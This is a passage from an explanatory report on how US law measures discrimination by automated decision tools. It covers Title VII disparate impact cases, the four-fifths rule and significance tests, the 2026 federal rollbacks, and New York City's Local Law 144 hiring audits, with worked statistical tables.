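However, the duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, and the fault in this score was in its label, the outcome it was trained to predict. The score excluded race, so a hospital would have to identify it only because it used age and sex. A similar tool that used only diagnoses and past costs might fall outside the duties to identify and mitigate, even if it had the same racial gap. The general ban on discrimination would still apply. The rule does not specify a fairness criterion or the outcome hospitals should test against.

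An October 2025 court decision struck down gender identity provisions of the 2024 regulations but left this rule in place. The government's online text, eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), still listed the rule's requirements in July 2026. Later that month, HHS changed related regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, color and national origin. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) reports that the department removed liability for practices with a discriminatory effect but no discriminatory purpose, effective immediately and without public comment.

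Section 1557's ban on race discrimination comes from Title VI, so the change may narrow what "discriminate" means in the rule on decision tools, even though the rule itself was not amended. A hospital in late 2026 still has to look for tools that use protected traits and reduce the risks those tools pose. It is much less clear that HHS would act over a racial gap like Impact Pro's, which arose from a choice of label without any evident intent to discriminate.

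## Disparate impact in employment law: what courts compare

HHS could drop liability for discriminatory effects by changing its own regulations, but the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, could not. Congress wrote that liability into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 when it amended the law in 1991. Title VII covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. A disparate impact claim under it has three steps, each of which requires a different measurement. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out these steps from the statute.

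| What someone must prove | Who must prove it | What the court compares | Nearest fairness criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A particular practice causes a disparate impact | The applicant or worker | Selection rates | Demographic parity |
| The practice is job related and consistent with business necessity | The employer | Test scores and job performance | Calibration, if the study compares groups |
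| The employer refuses an alternative practice with less impact | The applicant or worker | Selection rates and performance under both practices | Demographic parity, at similar accuracy |

Title VII therefore doesn't require demographic parity or equal error rates. A large gap in selection rates starts the inquiry, but good evidence that the test predicts performance can end it in the employer's favor.

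### Selection rates, and among whom

The Supreme Court created the disparate impact doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. The Court cited census figures showing that 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, against 12% of Black men, an impact ratio of 0.35. It also cited an earlier EEOC case in which 58% of white test-takers and 6% of Black test-takers passed a set of tests that included the same two. Nobody had shown that the diploma or the tests related to job performance, so the Court held both requirements unlawful, even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

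Those figures describe a state's population and another employer's tests, not Duke Power's applicants. Later cases showed how much the result can depend on the comparison pool. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), a suburban district near St. Louis had hired 405 teachers in two years, of whom 15, or 3.7%, were Black. With the city of St. Louis included in the pool, 15.4% of qualified teachers were Black, so the expected number of Black hires was about 62. Without the city, the share was 5.7% and the expected number was 23. The shortfall from 62 is too large to attribute to chance, but the shortfall from 23 isn't. The Court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide which pool was right.

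In *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989), workers at Alaskan salmon canneries compared the mostly nonwhite cannery workforce with the mostly white workforce in other jobs. The Supreme Court held that this comparison did not establish disparate impact in hiring for the other jobs, because it ignored who was qualified for them. The Court also required plaintiffs to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity.

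An auditor of an automated tool usually has an easier task, because the tool keeps a record of everyone it scored. But that record leaves out people who never applied. *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977) concerned height and weight minimums for prison guards in Alabama, which together excluded about 41% of American women and less than 1% of men. The Court accepted national figures because women who knew they were too short might not have applied. A job posting that lists an unnecessary requirement could also discourage people from applying, and the tool's selection rates wouldn't show it.

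### When the four-fifths rule and a significance test disagree

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC, the Labor and Justice Departments and the Civil Service Commission adopted in 1978. Enforcement agencies use it as a rough measure of how large a disparity is. A significance test instead measures how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. In *Hazelwood* and *Castaneda v. Partida*, both decided in 1977, the Supreme Court treated a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" as hard to attribute to chance. Chance alone produces a gap of more than two standard deviations about 5% of the time.

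For two selection rates, the auditor divides the difference between them by its standard error, which is:

√[q(1 − q)(1/n(A) + 1/n(B))]

Here q is the selection rate for both groups together, and n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of applicants. Two employers with the same selection rate for Group A can get opposite results:

| | Small employer | Large employer |
|---|---|---|
| Group A selected | 10 of 20 = 50% | 2,500 of 5,000 = 50% |
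| Group B selected | 7 of 20 = 35% | 2,250 of 5,000 = 45% |
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Standard deviations | 1.0 | 5.0 |

The small employer fails the four-fifths rule, but its gap could easily be due to chance. The large employer passes, even though its gap would almost never arise by chance. If it had selected the same total number of people at equal rates, it would have selected 125 more from Group B.

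Under the Guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference isn't statistically significant, and a ratio above 0.8 may count if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". The four-fifths rule does not bind courts. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank* (1988), four justices called it no more than a rule of thumb.

A vendor's tool may score millions of applicants, so nearly any gap will be statistically significant. The impact ratio can also mislead when a tool selects almost everyone or almost no one. If a first screen passes 98% of one group and 92% of another, the ratio is 0.94, but the second group is four times as likely to be rejected. If a tool selects 2% of one group and 1.5% of another, the ratio is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths test even though the rates differ by only half a percentage point. An auditor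 should report the ratio, the significance test and the number of people the gap represents.

### One unfair stage in a fair process

Hiring usually has several stages, and a later stage can offset a disparity from an earlier one. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency required candidates for promotion to supervisor to pass a written exam. The state then chose among those who passed in a way that favored Black candidates.

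| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the exam | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed the exam | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Won promotion | 11 (23%) | 35 (14%) | 1.70 |

The state argued that the "bottom line" was fair to Black candidates as a group. The Court disagreed, by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that Title VII protects individuals, and that Black candidates who failed an exam that might have had nothing to do with the job did not benefit when others were promoted. Justice Powell argued in dissent that a disparate impact claim rests on group statistics, so the employer should be able to answer it with group statistics.

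An employer therefore can't defend a résumé-screening tool by showing that its interviewers made up for the tool's disparity. The auditor has to measure selection rates in the tool's output, before any human decisions. Likewise, a tool with equal selection rates doesn't protect applicants from a prejudiced interviewer later in the process.

*Teal* is harder to apply when the tool doesn't reject anyone by itself. Many tools give a score that a recruiter weighs with other information, so they have no separate pass rate. The 1991 amendments partly address this: if a plaintiff can show that the elements of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice. An auditor can also test whether the score acts as a barrier in practice, for example by checking how often recruiters open applications that the tool ranked in the bottom half.

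The Uniform Guidelines are more lenient than *Teal*. If a selection process has no adverse impact overall, the agencies generally don't challenge its separate stages. This policy covers which cases the agencies bring, so it doesn't protect an employer from a private lawsuit.

### Proving that the test predicts performance

Once a plaintiff has shown a disparity, the employer has to justify the practice. *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975) shows how a court examines the evidence. Shortly before trial, a North Carolina paper mill hired a psychologist, who compared 105 current employees' scores on aptitude tests with rankings by their supervisors. The Court found the study inadequate for several reasons:

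- The scores correlated with the rankings in some groups of jobs but not in others.
- Supervisors ranked workers on a vague standard, and nobody could tell what each had in mind.
- The study covered mostly senior jobs, while the mill also used the tests for entry-level hiring.
- The workers in the study were experienced and white, while many applicants were neither.

The second objection is about the target label, and an auditor of the hiring tool would have the same doubt about the managers' reviews. The last objection is that a tool validated on one population may not work on another.

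The Uniform Guidelines turned this kind of scrutiny into a method called validation. An employer can show that scores correlate with job performance (criterion-related validation), that the test's content represents the job, or that the test measures a trait the job requires. The Guidelines generally require the correlation to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

The hiring tool from the earlier sections produces scores that have a correlation of 0.5 with success on the job across all 2,000 applicants, which is high for an employment test. But the employer hired only high scorers, so its personnel records include no low scorers for comparison and can't show any correlation. To validate the tool, the employer would have to score workers it hired some other way, as the paper mill did, or hire some applicants regardless of score.

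A correlation between test scores and job performance calculated for everyone together can hide differences between groups, so the Guidelines also define unfairness. A test may be unfair when one group usually scores lower and the difference in scores is not reflected in job performance. An employer whose test has an adverse impact should generally check for unfairness if it has enough data. The usual method is to fit a line relating performance to score for each group and compare the lines. If members of one group perform better than others with the same score, the test underpredicts their performance.

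This definition is close to calibration but narrower, since it protects only the lower-scoring group. The hiring tool passes even though its impact ratio is 0.33.

The Guidelines' remedy is less clear. An employer that finds unfairness may replace the test or use it differently, so that the chance of selection is compatible with the chance of success. If "compatible" means that people with an equal chance of success have an equal chance of selection, calibrated scores and a common cut-off are enough. If it means that a group's share of selections should match its share of successful workers, the hiring tool fails, because Group B would supply 300 of the 800 successful workers (38%) but receives 200 of the 800 selections (25%).

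### Repairs that Title VII forbids

The federal government once used a fix for unequal error rates. From 1981, the US Employment Service encouraged state job centers to convert applicants' scores on its General Aptitude Test Battery into percentiles within three groups: Black, Hispanic and everyone else. A Black applicant who did better than 70% of Black test-takers ranked the same as a white applicant who did better than 70% of the third group.

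In 1989 a National Research Council committee reviewed the practice. It found that the test did not generally underpredict Black workers' performance, so the test was not unfair in the Guidelines' sense. But the test predicted performance only modestly, and its errors meant that capable minority workers were less likely to be referred than equally capable white workers. For this reason, the committee recommended continuing to adjust scores. In the terms of this debate, it accepted that the test was roughly calibrated and argued for equal opportunity, the weaker form of equalized odds.

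Congress rejected that remedy two years later. The 1991 Act added 42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2(l), which makes it unlawful, when selecting people for jobs or promotion, to "adjust the scores of," "use different cutoff scores for," or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

This rules out both repairs of the hiring tool, because each selected a different share of low scorers from each group. Reich and Vijaykumar's result allows the difference to be moved from the cut-offs into the scores, but the ban covers adjusted scores too. An employer might argue that a model that ranks résumés isn't a "test", a word the statute doesn't define. But the employer would still have to explain why choosing a cut-off by race is not ordinary intentional discrimination.

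The ban can also block a change that would improve calibration. Suppose that women with a score of 60 perform as well as men with a score of 70. If ten points were added to women's scores, equal scores would predict equal performance, but the scores would be adjusted on the basis of sex. It is safer to find what the model misses about women's work and measure it for everyone.

Physical tests are a partial exception. The FBI required male trainees to do 30 push-ups and female trainees 14, and a man who did 29 sued. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a federal appeals court held that an employer may set different fitness standards for men and women if they reflect physiological differences and are equally hard for both to meet. That reasoning is hard to extend to race or to a score that predicts job performance.

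### Ricci and throwing out a result

Employers can also break the law by discarding a test because of its racial results. In 2003, New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters an exam for promotion to lieutenant. The pass rates were 58% for white candidates (25 of 43), 32% for Black candidates (6 of 19) and 20% for Hispanic candidates (3 of 15). All ten candidates eligible for the open posts were white. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit, and firefighters who had done well on the exam then sued the city.

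In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters. It held that discarding the exam results because of race was intentional discrimination, which the city could justify only with a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. The impact ratios, 0.54 and 0.34, were far below 0.8, but they were enough only for the first step of a disparate impact claim. The city lacked strong evidence for the rest of the claim, which required either that the exam was not job related or that the city had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact.

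An audit that reports only impact ratios therefore gives an employer little legal justification for withdrawing a tool's decisions. The employer has a much better case if the auditor also finds that the scores barely predict performance, or that an available alternative works as well with a smaller gap between groups.

The Court also considered whether the city could have weighted its written and oral exams differently. A different weighting might have helped Black candidates, but the Court thought that adopting it after seeing the results could have violated the ban on altering results based on race.

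### Changing a model before anyone is scored

*Ricci* left employers more freedom to change a test before giving it. The Court stated that Title VII doesn't prevent an employer from considering, at that stage, how to design a test that gives everyone a fair opportunity regardless of race. Most repairs to a model happen before it is used or between versions, so it matters a lot how broadly courts read this passage.

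In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), law professor Pauline Kim argues that *Ricci v. DeStefano* allows an employer to audit a tool, find a disparity and revise the tool for later applicants. She reasons that the New Haven firefighters in *Ricci* had studied for a particular exam and earned their results, while applicants have no similar claim to a future version of a model. Kim was responding to *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), in which Joshua Kroll and colleagues read *Ricci* as a warning against corrections after the fact and therefore recommended designing tools to be nondiscriminatory from the start.

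The Office of Legal Counsel takes a much stricter position, arguing that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Under that reading, an employer choosing between two models that both ignore race could break the law by picking one for its better impact ratio. The office relies partly on Justice Alito's dissent when the Supreme Court declined to hear *Coalition for TJ*. The dissent isn't the law, because the Court left in place a ruling that upheld a school's race-neutral admissions policy.

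The strict reading is also hard to reconcile with the third step of a disparate impact claim, which the office accepts. Under that step, an employer is liable if it refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact. To know whether an alternative has less impact, the employer must compare its racial results with those of the current practice. If the employer then switches because of that comparison, it has acted for a racial reason. The opinion leaves open how an employer could lawfully switch.

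| Change | Legal position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cut-offs or score adjustments that differ by race or sex | § 2000e-2(l) forbids them for employment-related tests |
| Discarding results because of their racial pattern | Unlawful without a strong basis in evidence of liability |
| Using race in training, to shrink a gap, but not when scoring applicants | Disputed |
| Choosing the model with the smaller gap among equally accurate ones | Lawful on the broad reading of *Ricci*, doubtful on the strict one |
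| Replacing a poor label, or removing a factor unrelated to the job | Strongest case, especially if accuracy improves |

An employer that makes the last kind of change should record its effect on accuracy as well as on selection rates, because the accuracy record provides a reason for the change that is valid even under the strict reading. Lenders have worked more than employers on the separate problem of finding the alternative models.

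### The Justice Department's three limits

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority. The Justice Department presented its opinion of June 9, 2026, written by the Office of Legal Counsel for the EEOC, as part of carrying out that order. The office concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they base liability on effects alone and push employers to consider race. It would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination, subject to three limits.

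One limit would let an employer establish business necessity by showing only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose. The office presumes that aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements are job related, though the Court struck down requirements of both kinds in *Griggs*. The office replies that Duke Power's conduct carried a serious risk of intentional discrimination, because the company had rigidly segregated its jobs and introduced a test on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair point about the facts, but the Court accepted the finding of no intent and based its decision on the consequences.

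The 1991 Act is also awkward for the office. Congress said it meant to codify "business necessity" as the Court had explained it in *Griggs* and other cases before *Wards Cove*. Even under *Wards Cove*, which Congress considered too easy on employers, an insubstantial justification was not enough.

Another limit requires the plaintiff to prove that the practice itself, not some outside factor, caused the disparity. This limit has the best support in the text, since the statute requires a "particular employment practice" that "causes" the impact. But it is hard to decide what counts as an outside factor. If unequal schooling did, the plaintiffs in *Griggs* would have lost, because Black men in North Carolina had fewer diplomas after decades of segregated schools. A narrower reading, that the plaintiff must show the tool's own rule produced the gap, is much easier to reconcile with the cases.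 An auditor can test that by comparing the makeup of the pool before and after the tool ran.

The last limit requires the plaintiff to offer an alternative that works "just as well", taking cost into account. Suppose an alternative to the hiring tool also selects 800 people, but 480 from Group A and 320 from Group B, which raises the impact ratio from 0.33 to 0.67. Of those selected, 552 succeed instead of 560, so the success rate falls from 70% to 69%. That difference is well within the margin of error for 800 people. The plaintiff would still lose, because the office holds that a "reasonably debatable" difference in effectiveness is not enough to meet the requirement.

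A court following *Albemarle* might decide differently, because the question there was whether another test would also serve the employer's legitimate interest in good work. The statute requires courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*. The office cites *Wards Cove* for its standard, but that case was quoting the *Watson* plurality from 1988, so the statute doesn't by itself rule out the office's standard.

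The office draws most of its constitutional argument from two cases about other laws. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but warned that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), it limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The office's opinion normally guides federal agencies, but it does not bind courts. A court could extend *Callais* to Title VII, but it would have to address the burdens that Congress assigned to each side in the statute.

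Critics also defend the doctrine on practical grounds. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows (2026) argues that the doctrine is right to test whether any screening device measures what the job requires. She worries that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain. The office's opinion doesn't discuss automated tools, but if a résumé ranker counts as presumptively job related under its reading, the employer could win without any evidence that the scores predict performance.

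The office has a stronger practical complaint about the validation rules. It counts 34 "essential" items that an employer must document for a criterion-related study, and many small employers could not produce them. This burden is a better reason to simplify the rules than to stop checking whether a test works, particularly when software already records the scores.

### What the agencies have withdrawn

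The EEOC has started to put the opinion into effect. On June 29, 2026, it voted to rescind its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, the guidelines encouraged employers to conduct a "reasonable self-analysis" and allowed them to take reasonable action if it revealed adverse impact. Employers that were sued could plead good-faith reliance on the guidelines, but DirectEmployers (2026) reports that this defense is no longer available for actions taken after the rescission. An employer that now repairs a tool because of an audit therefore has one fewer defense if people disadvantaged by the repair sue.

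The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring regulations, effective July 31 according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. In October the EEOC rescinded its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, effective immediately.

Rescinding the Uniform Guidelines has taken longer. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the EEOC expected to finalize the rescission in November 2026, effective January 2027. By October the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. News coverage up to early December reported no final rule, so the Guidelines were apparently still in force. The planned rescission would not change how other agencies interpret the Guidelines.

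On July 23 the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by job category, race and sex. Seyfarth notes that the commission split 2–1 over this, and that Commissioner Kotagal defended the data as useful for disparate impact work. The reports cover current workers rather than applicants, so an auditor couldn't use them to calculate a tool's selection rates. A separate proposal to end the Guidelines' recordkeeping requirements matters more for audits, because it would remove the federal duty to keep records that allow analysis of selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity.

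### Private lawsuits and New Jersey's rules

Title VII remains in force despite these changes. A worker must file a charge with the EEOC before suing, but can go to court even if the agency declines to act. The National Law Review points out that rescinding the Guidelines would remove employers' accepted method of proving business necessity but not their liability. Courts may still treat the Guidelines' validation principles as persuasive, so an employer that discards its validation records could lose the evidence it needs.

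The best-known private case over an AI hiring tool is *Mobley v. Workday*, in federal court in California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and received no offers. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. A vendor may therefore be liable alongside its customers. In May 2025 she preliminarily allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over.

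Neither ruling decided whether Workday's tools discriminate or which statistics would prove it. The age claim falls outside much of the dispute over Title VII because it rests on the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. Under that law, an employer can defend a practice by showing that it was based on a reasonable factor other than age. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly left age claims out of its opinion, saying they don't raise the same constitutional problems. The four-fifths rule doesn't cover age. An auditor who tests only the race and sex categories in the Uniform Guidelines would therefore miss the age claim, which has gone further than any other claim against Workday.

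States can also keep disparate impact under their own laws. In December 2025, New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted rules that set out the doctrine under the state's Law Against Discrimination and expressly apply it to automated employment decision tools. An employer must show that a practice with a disparate impact is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest, and the practice can still be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would achieve the same interest. This test is much more demanding than "rational, convenient, or helpful". A company that hires in New Jersey therefore needs evidence that its tool's scores predict performance, even if no federal agency would ask for it.

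## New York City's hiring audits: selection rates written into law

New York City's Local Law 144 is much less demanding than New Jersey's rules. It requires employers to publish how often a hiring tool selects people of each sex and race, but not to show that the tool's scores predict anything. The city chose to measure demographic parity but does not require employers to achieve it.

### Which tools need an audit

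The City Council passed the law in 2021. An employer needs an audit if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" a person's judgment. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) limits that phrase to three situations:

- The employer relies on the tool's output and nothing else.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other single factor.
- The employer lets the output overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's decision.

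An employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight and each of two interviews 30% needs an audit, but an employer that weights all three equally doesn't. Few employers write such weights down, so one whose recruiters "consider everything" can easily conclude that the law doesn't apply to it.

The tool must also use a model in which a computer chose at least some of the inputs or their weights. The law doesn't cover a filter that a manager writes by hand, such as one that rejects everyone without a diploma, although the Supreme Court struck down a diploma requirement in *Griggs*.

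The law's scope narrowed during drafting, then widened slightly in DCWP's final rules. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, reports that the law would originally have covered most automated hiring tools. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York City Issues Final Rule on AI Bias Audit Law*, the final rules dropped a condition that would have excluded tools whose developers had not refined them with cross-validation or separate test data.

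Employers must tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least 10 business days before using it. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process if one is available, but the rules don't require employers to offer one.

### Calculating an audit table

The auditor calculates one of two rates for each category of applicants:

Selection rate = number selected ÷ number of applicants in the category

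Scoring rate = number scoring above the median of the whole sample ÷ number of applicants in the category

The auditor calculates impact ratios from selection rates for tools that select or classify people, and from scoring rates for tools that give them scores. The auditor does this separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for every combination of the two.

In this invented example, a tool screens 1,400 applicants. The employer doesn't know the sex or race of 180 of them, so the auditor reports that number and leaves them out of the table.

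| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 610 | 299 | 49.0% | 1.00 |
| Women | 610 | 265 | 43.4% | 0.89 |
| White | 800 | 392 | 49.0% | 1.00 |
| Black | 400 | 166 | 41.5% | 0.85 |
| Native American | 20 | 6 | 30.0% | Excluded |
| White men | 400 | 200 | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| White women | 400 | 192 | 48.0% | 0.96 |
| Black men | 200 | 96 | 48.0% | 0.96 |
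| Black women | 200 | 70 | 35.0% | 0.70 |

The ratios for sex and for race are above the four-fifths line, but the ratio for Black women is well below it. An audit limited to the first five rows would have missed this. The gap between Black women and white men is about 3.5 standard deviations, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The rules don't require the auditor to publish a significance test, but anyone can calculate one from the applicant numbers and selection rates.

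The 20 Native American applicants fall under the 2% exclusion, so the auditor may leave out their impact ratio, which would have been 0.61.

A small category can also distort every other category's ratio if it has the highest rate. One of DCWP's sample audits covers 168 applicants whom a tool scored for "culture fit". Two categories share the highest scoring rate, 75%. One of them is Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, where three of the four applicants scored above the median. If the fourth had too, the highest rate would have been 100%, and the ratios for the other categories would have fallen by about a quarter. The auditor could not exclude this category, because four people are 2.4% of the sample.

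In the same sample audit, ten of the 14 combined categories have impact ratios below 0.8, and the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. The law sets no pass mark, so the employer could keep using the tool.

### The scoring rate misses the top of the ranking

Many tools rank applicants instead of accepting or rejecting them, and recruiters then work down from the top. The scoring rate looks only at the middle of the ranking. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 people in Group A and 1,000 in Group B:

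| Employer interviews | From Group A | From Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% (the scoring rate) | 500 | 500 | 1.00 |
| Top 20% | 240 | 160 | 0.67 |
| Top 10% | 140 | 60 | 0.43 |
| Top 5% | 80 | 20 | 0.25 |

The published impact ratio is a perfect 1.00, but an employer that interviews the top 100 people will see four from Group A for every one from Group B.

DCWP's first draft, in September 2022, would have compared the groups' average scores. The second draft, that December, replaced averages with the scoring rate, which DCWP kept in the final rules. Before those rules came out, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues had argued in *Local Law 144* (2023) that neither measure was reliable. In their simplest example, the two groups have the same average and median, but one group's scores are more spread out. Both measures give a ratio of 1.00 however large the difference in spread,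 even though a high cut-off favors the group with the wider spread and a low cut-off favors the other.

Filippi and colleagues, who worked at the London company Holistic AI, also tested real recruitment data. A company had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100, and it accepted those who scored above 50. The researchers knew the sex and ethnicity of 77,460 candidates, so they could test each model for both traits, making 20 combinations. In four of these, at least one group fell on different sides of the four-fifths line depending on whether the cut-off was the median or the company's actual 50.

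| Group (one model per row) | Impact ratio at the median | Impact ratio at the real cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more ethnicities | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Two or more ethnicities | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Black | 0.800 | 0.786 |
| Asian | 0.80 (just below the line) | 0.91 |

The difference in the third row is trivial, and in the fourth the scoring rate exaggerates the problem. So the data show that the scoring rate can be wrong by about 0.1 in either direction, but not that it usually hides bias. The company's cut-off was near the middle of the ranking, and the error could be much larger for an employer that interviews only the top few percent.

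Filippi and colleagues propose two replacements: the average impact ratio over all possible cut-offs, and the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. For the group in the first row, these are 0.83 and 65%. Both measures include cut-offs that no employer would use, unless the auditor adjusts the measures for how many people the employer expects to reject. If the employer uses a fixed cut-off, as this company did, Filippi and colleagues recommend treating the tool as one that selects people. For a ranking tool, the auditor could similarly report the ratio among the people recruiters contacted.

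The scoring rate can also fail when a tool uses only a few distinct scores. If it gives applicants one to five stars and 60% get five, the median is five and nobody scores above it. Every group's scoring rate is then zero, and the impact ratio is zero divided by zero.

### Pooled data can hide a gap or create one

Employers that use the same vendor's tool may share one audit based on all their applicants. An employer can rely on a shared audit if it has contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Even an employer with plenty of its own data may use a shared audit. The rules don't require separate results for each employer or job.

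Sarah Bana, an economist at Chapman University, explains the problem in Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, with a tool that favors a group for warehouse jobs and disfavors it for finance jobs. With invented numbers:

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 160 of 200 = 80% | 100 of 200 = 50% | 1.60 |
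| Finance jobs | 40 of 200 = 20% | 100 of 200 = 50% | 0.40 |
| Pooled | 200 of 400 = 50% | 200 of 400 = 50% | 1.00 |

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found racial gaps in the recommendations of pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on how they play online games. They studied about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Overall, the tool recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 0.90 times the highest, well above the 0.80 needed to pass a four-fifths test.

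They then tested each position separately, counting a gap only if it was statistically significant and the impact ratio was below 0.8, and corrected for the number of tests. Of the positions with enough data, 10.6% had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3% on Asian applicants. Adverse impact was more common in popular positions, so 26% of applications from Black applicants went to positions with an adverse impact on them. Grouping positions by occupation again hid nearly all of these gaps.

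Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how good the applicants were, so the gaps don't prove that any employer broke the law. About 60% of the applicants' records also had no information on race. The study is still strong evidence against pooling, because the pooled and separate results come from the same applications. The researchers recommend that auditors calculate impact ratios for each position, and note that this may contradict the city's worked example, which merges data from several employers.

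Pooling can also create a gap that no employer is responsible for. Suppose one employer selects 60% of every group and another selects 20% of every group. If 300 of 400 white applicants and 100 of 400 Black applicants apply to the first employer, and the rest apply to the second, the pooled selection rates are 50% and 30%. The impact ratio is 0.60, even though each employer selected both groups at the same rate.

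### Why the city measured selection rates

The law requires an audit to test for disparate impact. DCWP says it chose its formulas because they are consistent with the Uniform Guidelines, so an employer can use figures much like those that federal agencies already use. Selection rates are also more practical, because most employers have no outcomes for rejected applicants and so could not have tested equalized odds. Filippi and colleagues limited their study to selection rates for much the same reason.

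Missing outcomes are a good reason to leave out error rates, but a weaker reason to leave out all evidence that a tool works. An employer can observe the people it hires and could at least report whether those with higher scores performed better. Because the city's audit leaves out such evidence, a tool that scored thousands of applicants at random would look excellent, with impact ratios close to 1.

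For each job, pymetrics, for example, trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current workers from random people in its database. A high score therefore meant that someone played the games as current workers did, not necessarily that they were likely to do the job well. An auditor could calculate every ratio the city requires without learning what the model was trained to predict.

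The rules also leave unclear whose decisions the selection rate measures. In one example, 100 Hispanic women apply and the employer selects 40 for an interview "after use of an AEDT", the law's term for a covered tool. If a recruiter chose those 40 with the tool's help, the rate reflects both the recruiter's judgment and the tool's output. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the law doesn't specify whether to audit the tool alone, the whole hiring process or part of it. After *Connecticut v. Teal*, an employer worried about a lawsuit would want separate figures for the tool.

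The rules set a minimum, and auditors can do more. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes an audit for this law that also checks governance and risk, on the grounds that ratios alone can't capture the effects of bias. A vendor that wants only to satisfy the law has little reason to pay for the extra checks.

DCWP received two rounds of comments from employers, employment agencies, law firms, developers and advocacy groups. After the first round, it replaced average scores and narrowed the definition of a covered tool. After the second, it allowed auditors to exclude small categories and required them to count applicants of unknown sex or race. It did not add a pass mark or any test of job performance in either round.

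### Few employers publish audits

Employers published only 19 audits in the law's first six months, according to a count by Groves and colleagues (2024) cited in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. In a study by Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers in early 2024 and found audit reports from 18, or about 5%, and transparency notices from 13.

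The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used a covered tool, and others may have decided that theirs wasn't covered because their recruiters' judgment outweighed its score. Nobody outside the company can tell which, and the study's title, *Null Compliance*, refers to this situation. An employer with embarrassing ratios also has more reason to conclude that its tool isn't covered, so the published audits probably look better than a full set would.

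Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 public audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, and describe extensive difficulties in locating them. Each employer posts results on its own website, so comparing employers is slow even for researchers.

Eticas, an audit firm, built software to automate the calculations the city requires. Two of its staff, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, report in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) difficulties with data requirements, the choice of metrics and the reliability of employers' data. Even the simplest of the three main criteria is hard to audit if employers' records are incomplete.

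### The Comptroller's review and a new commissioner

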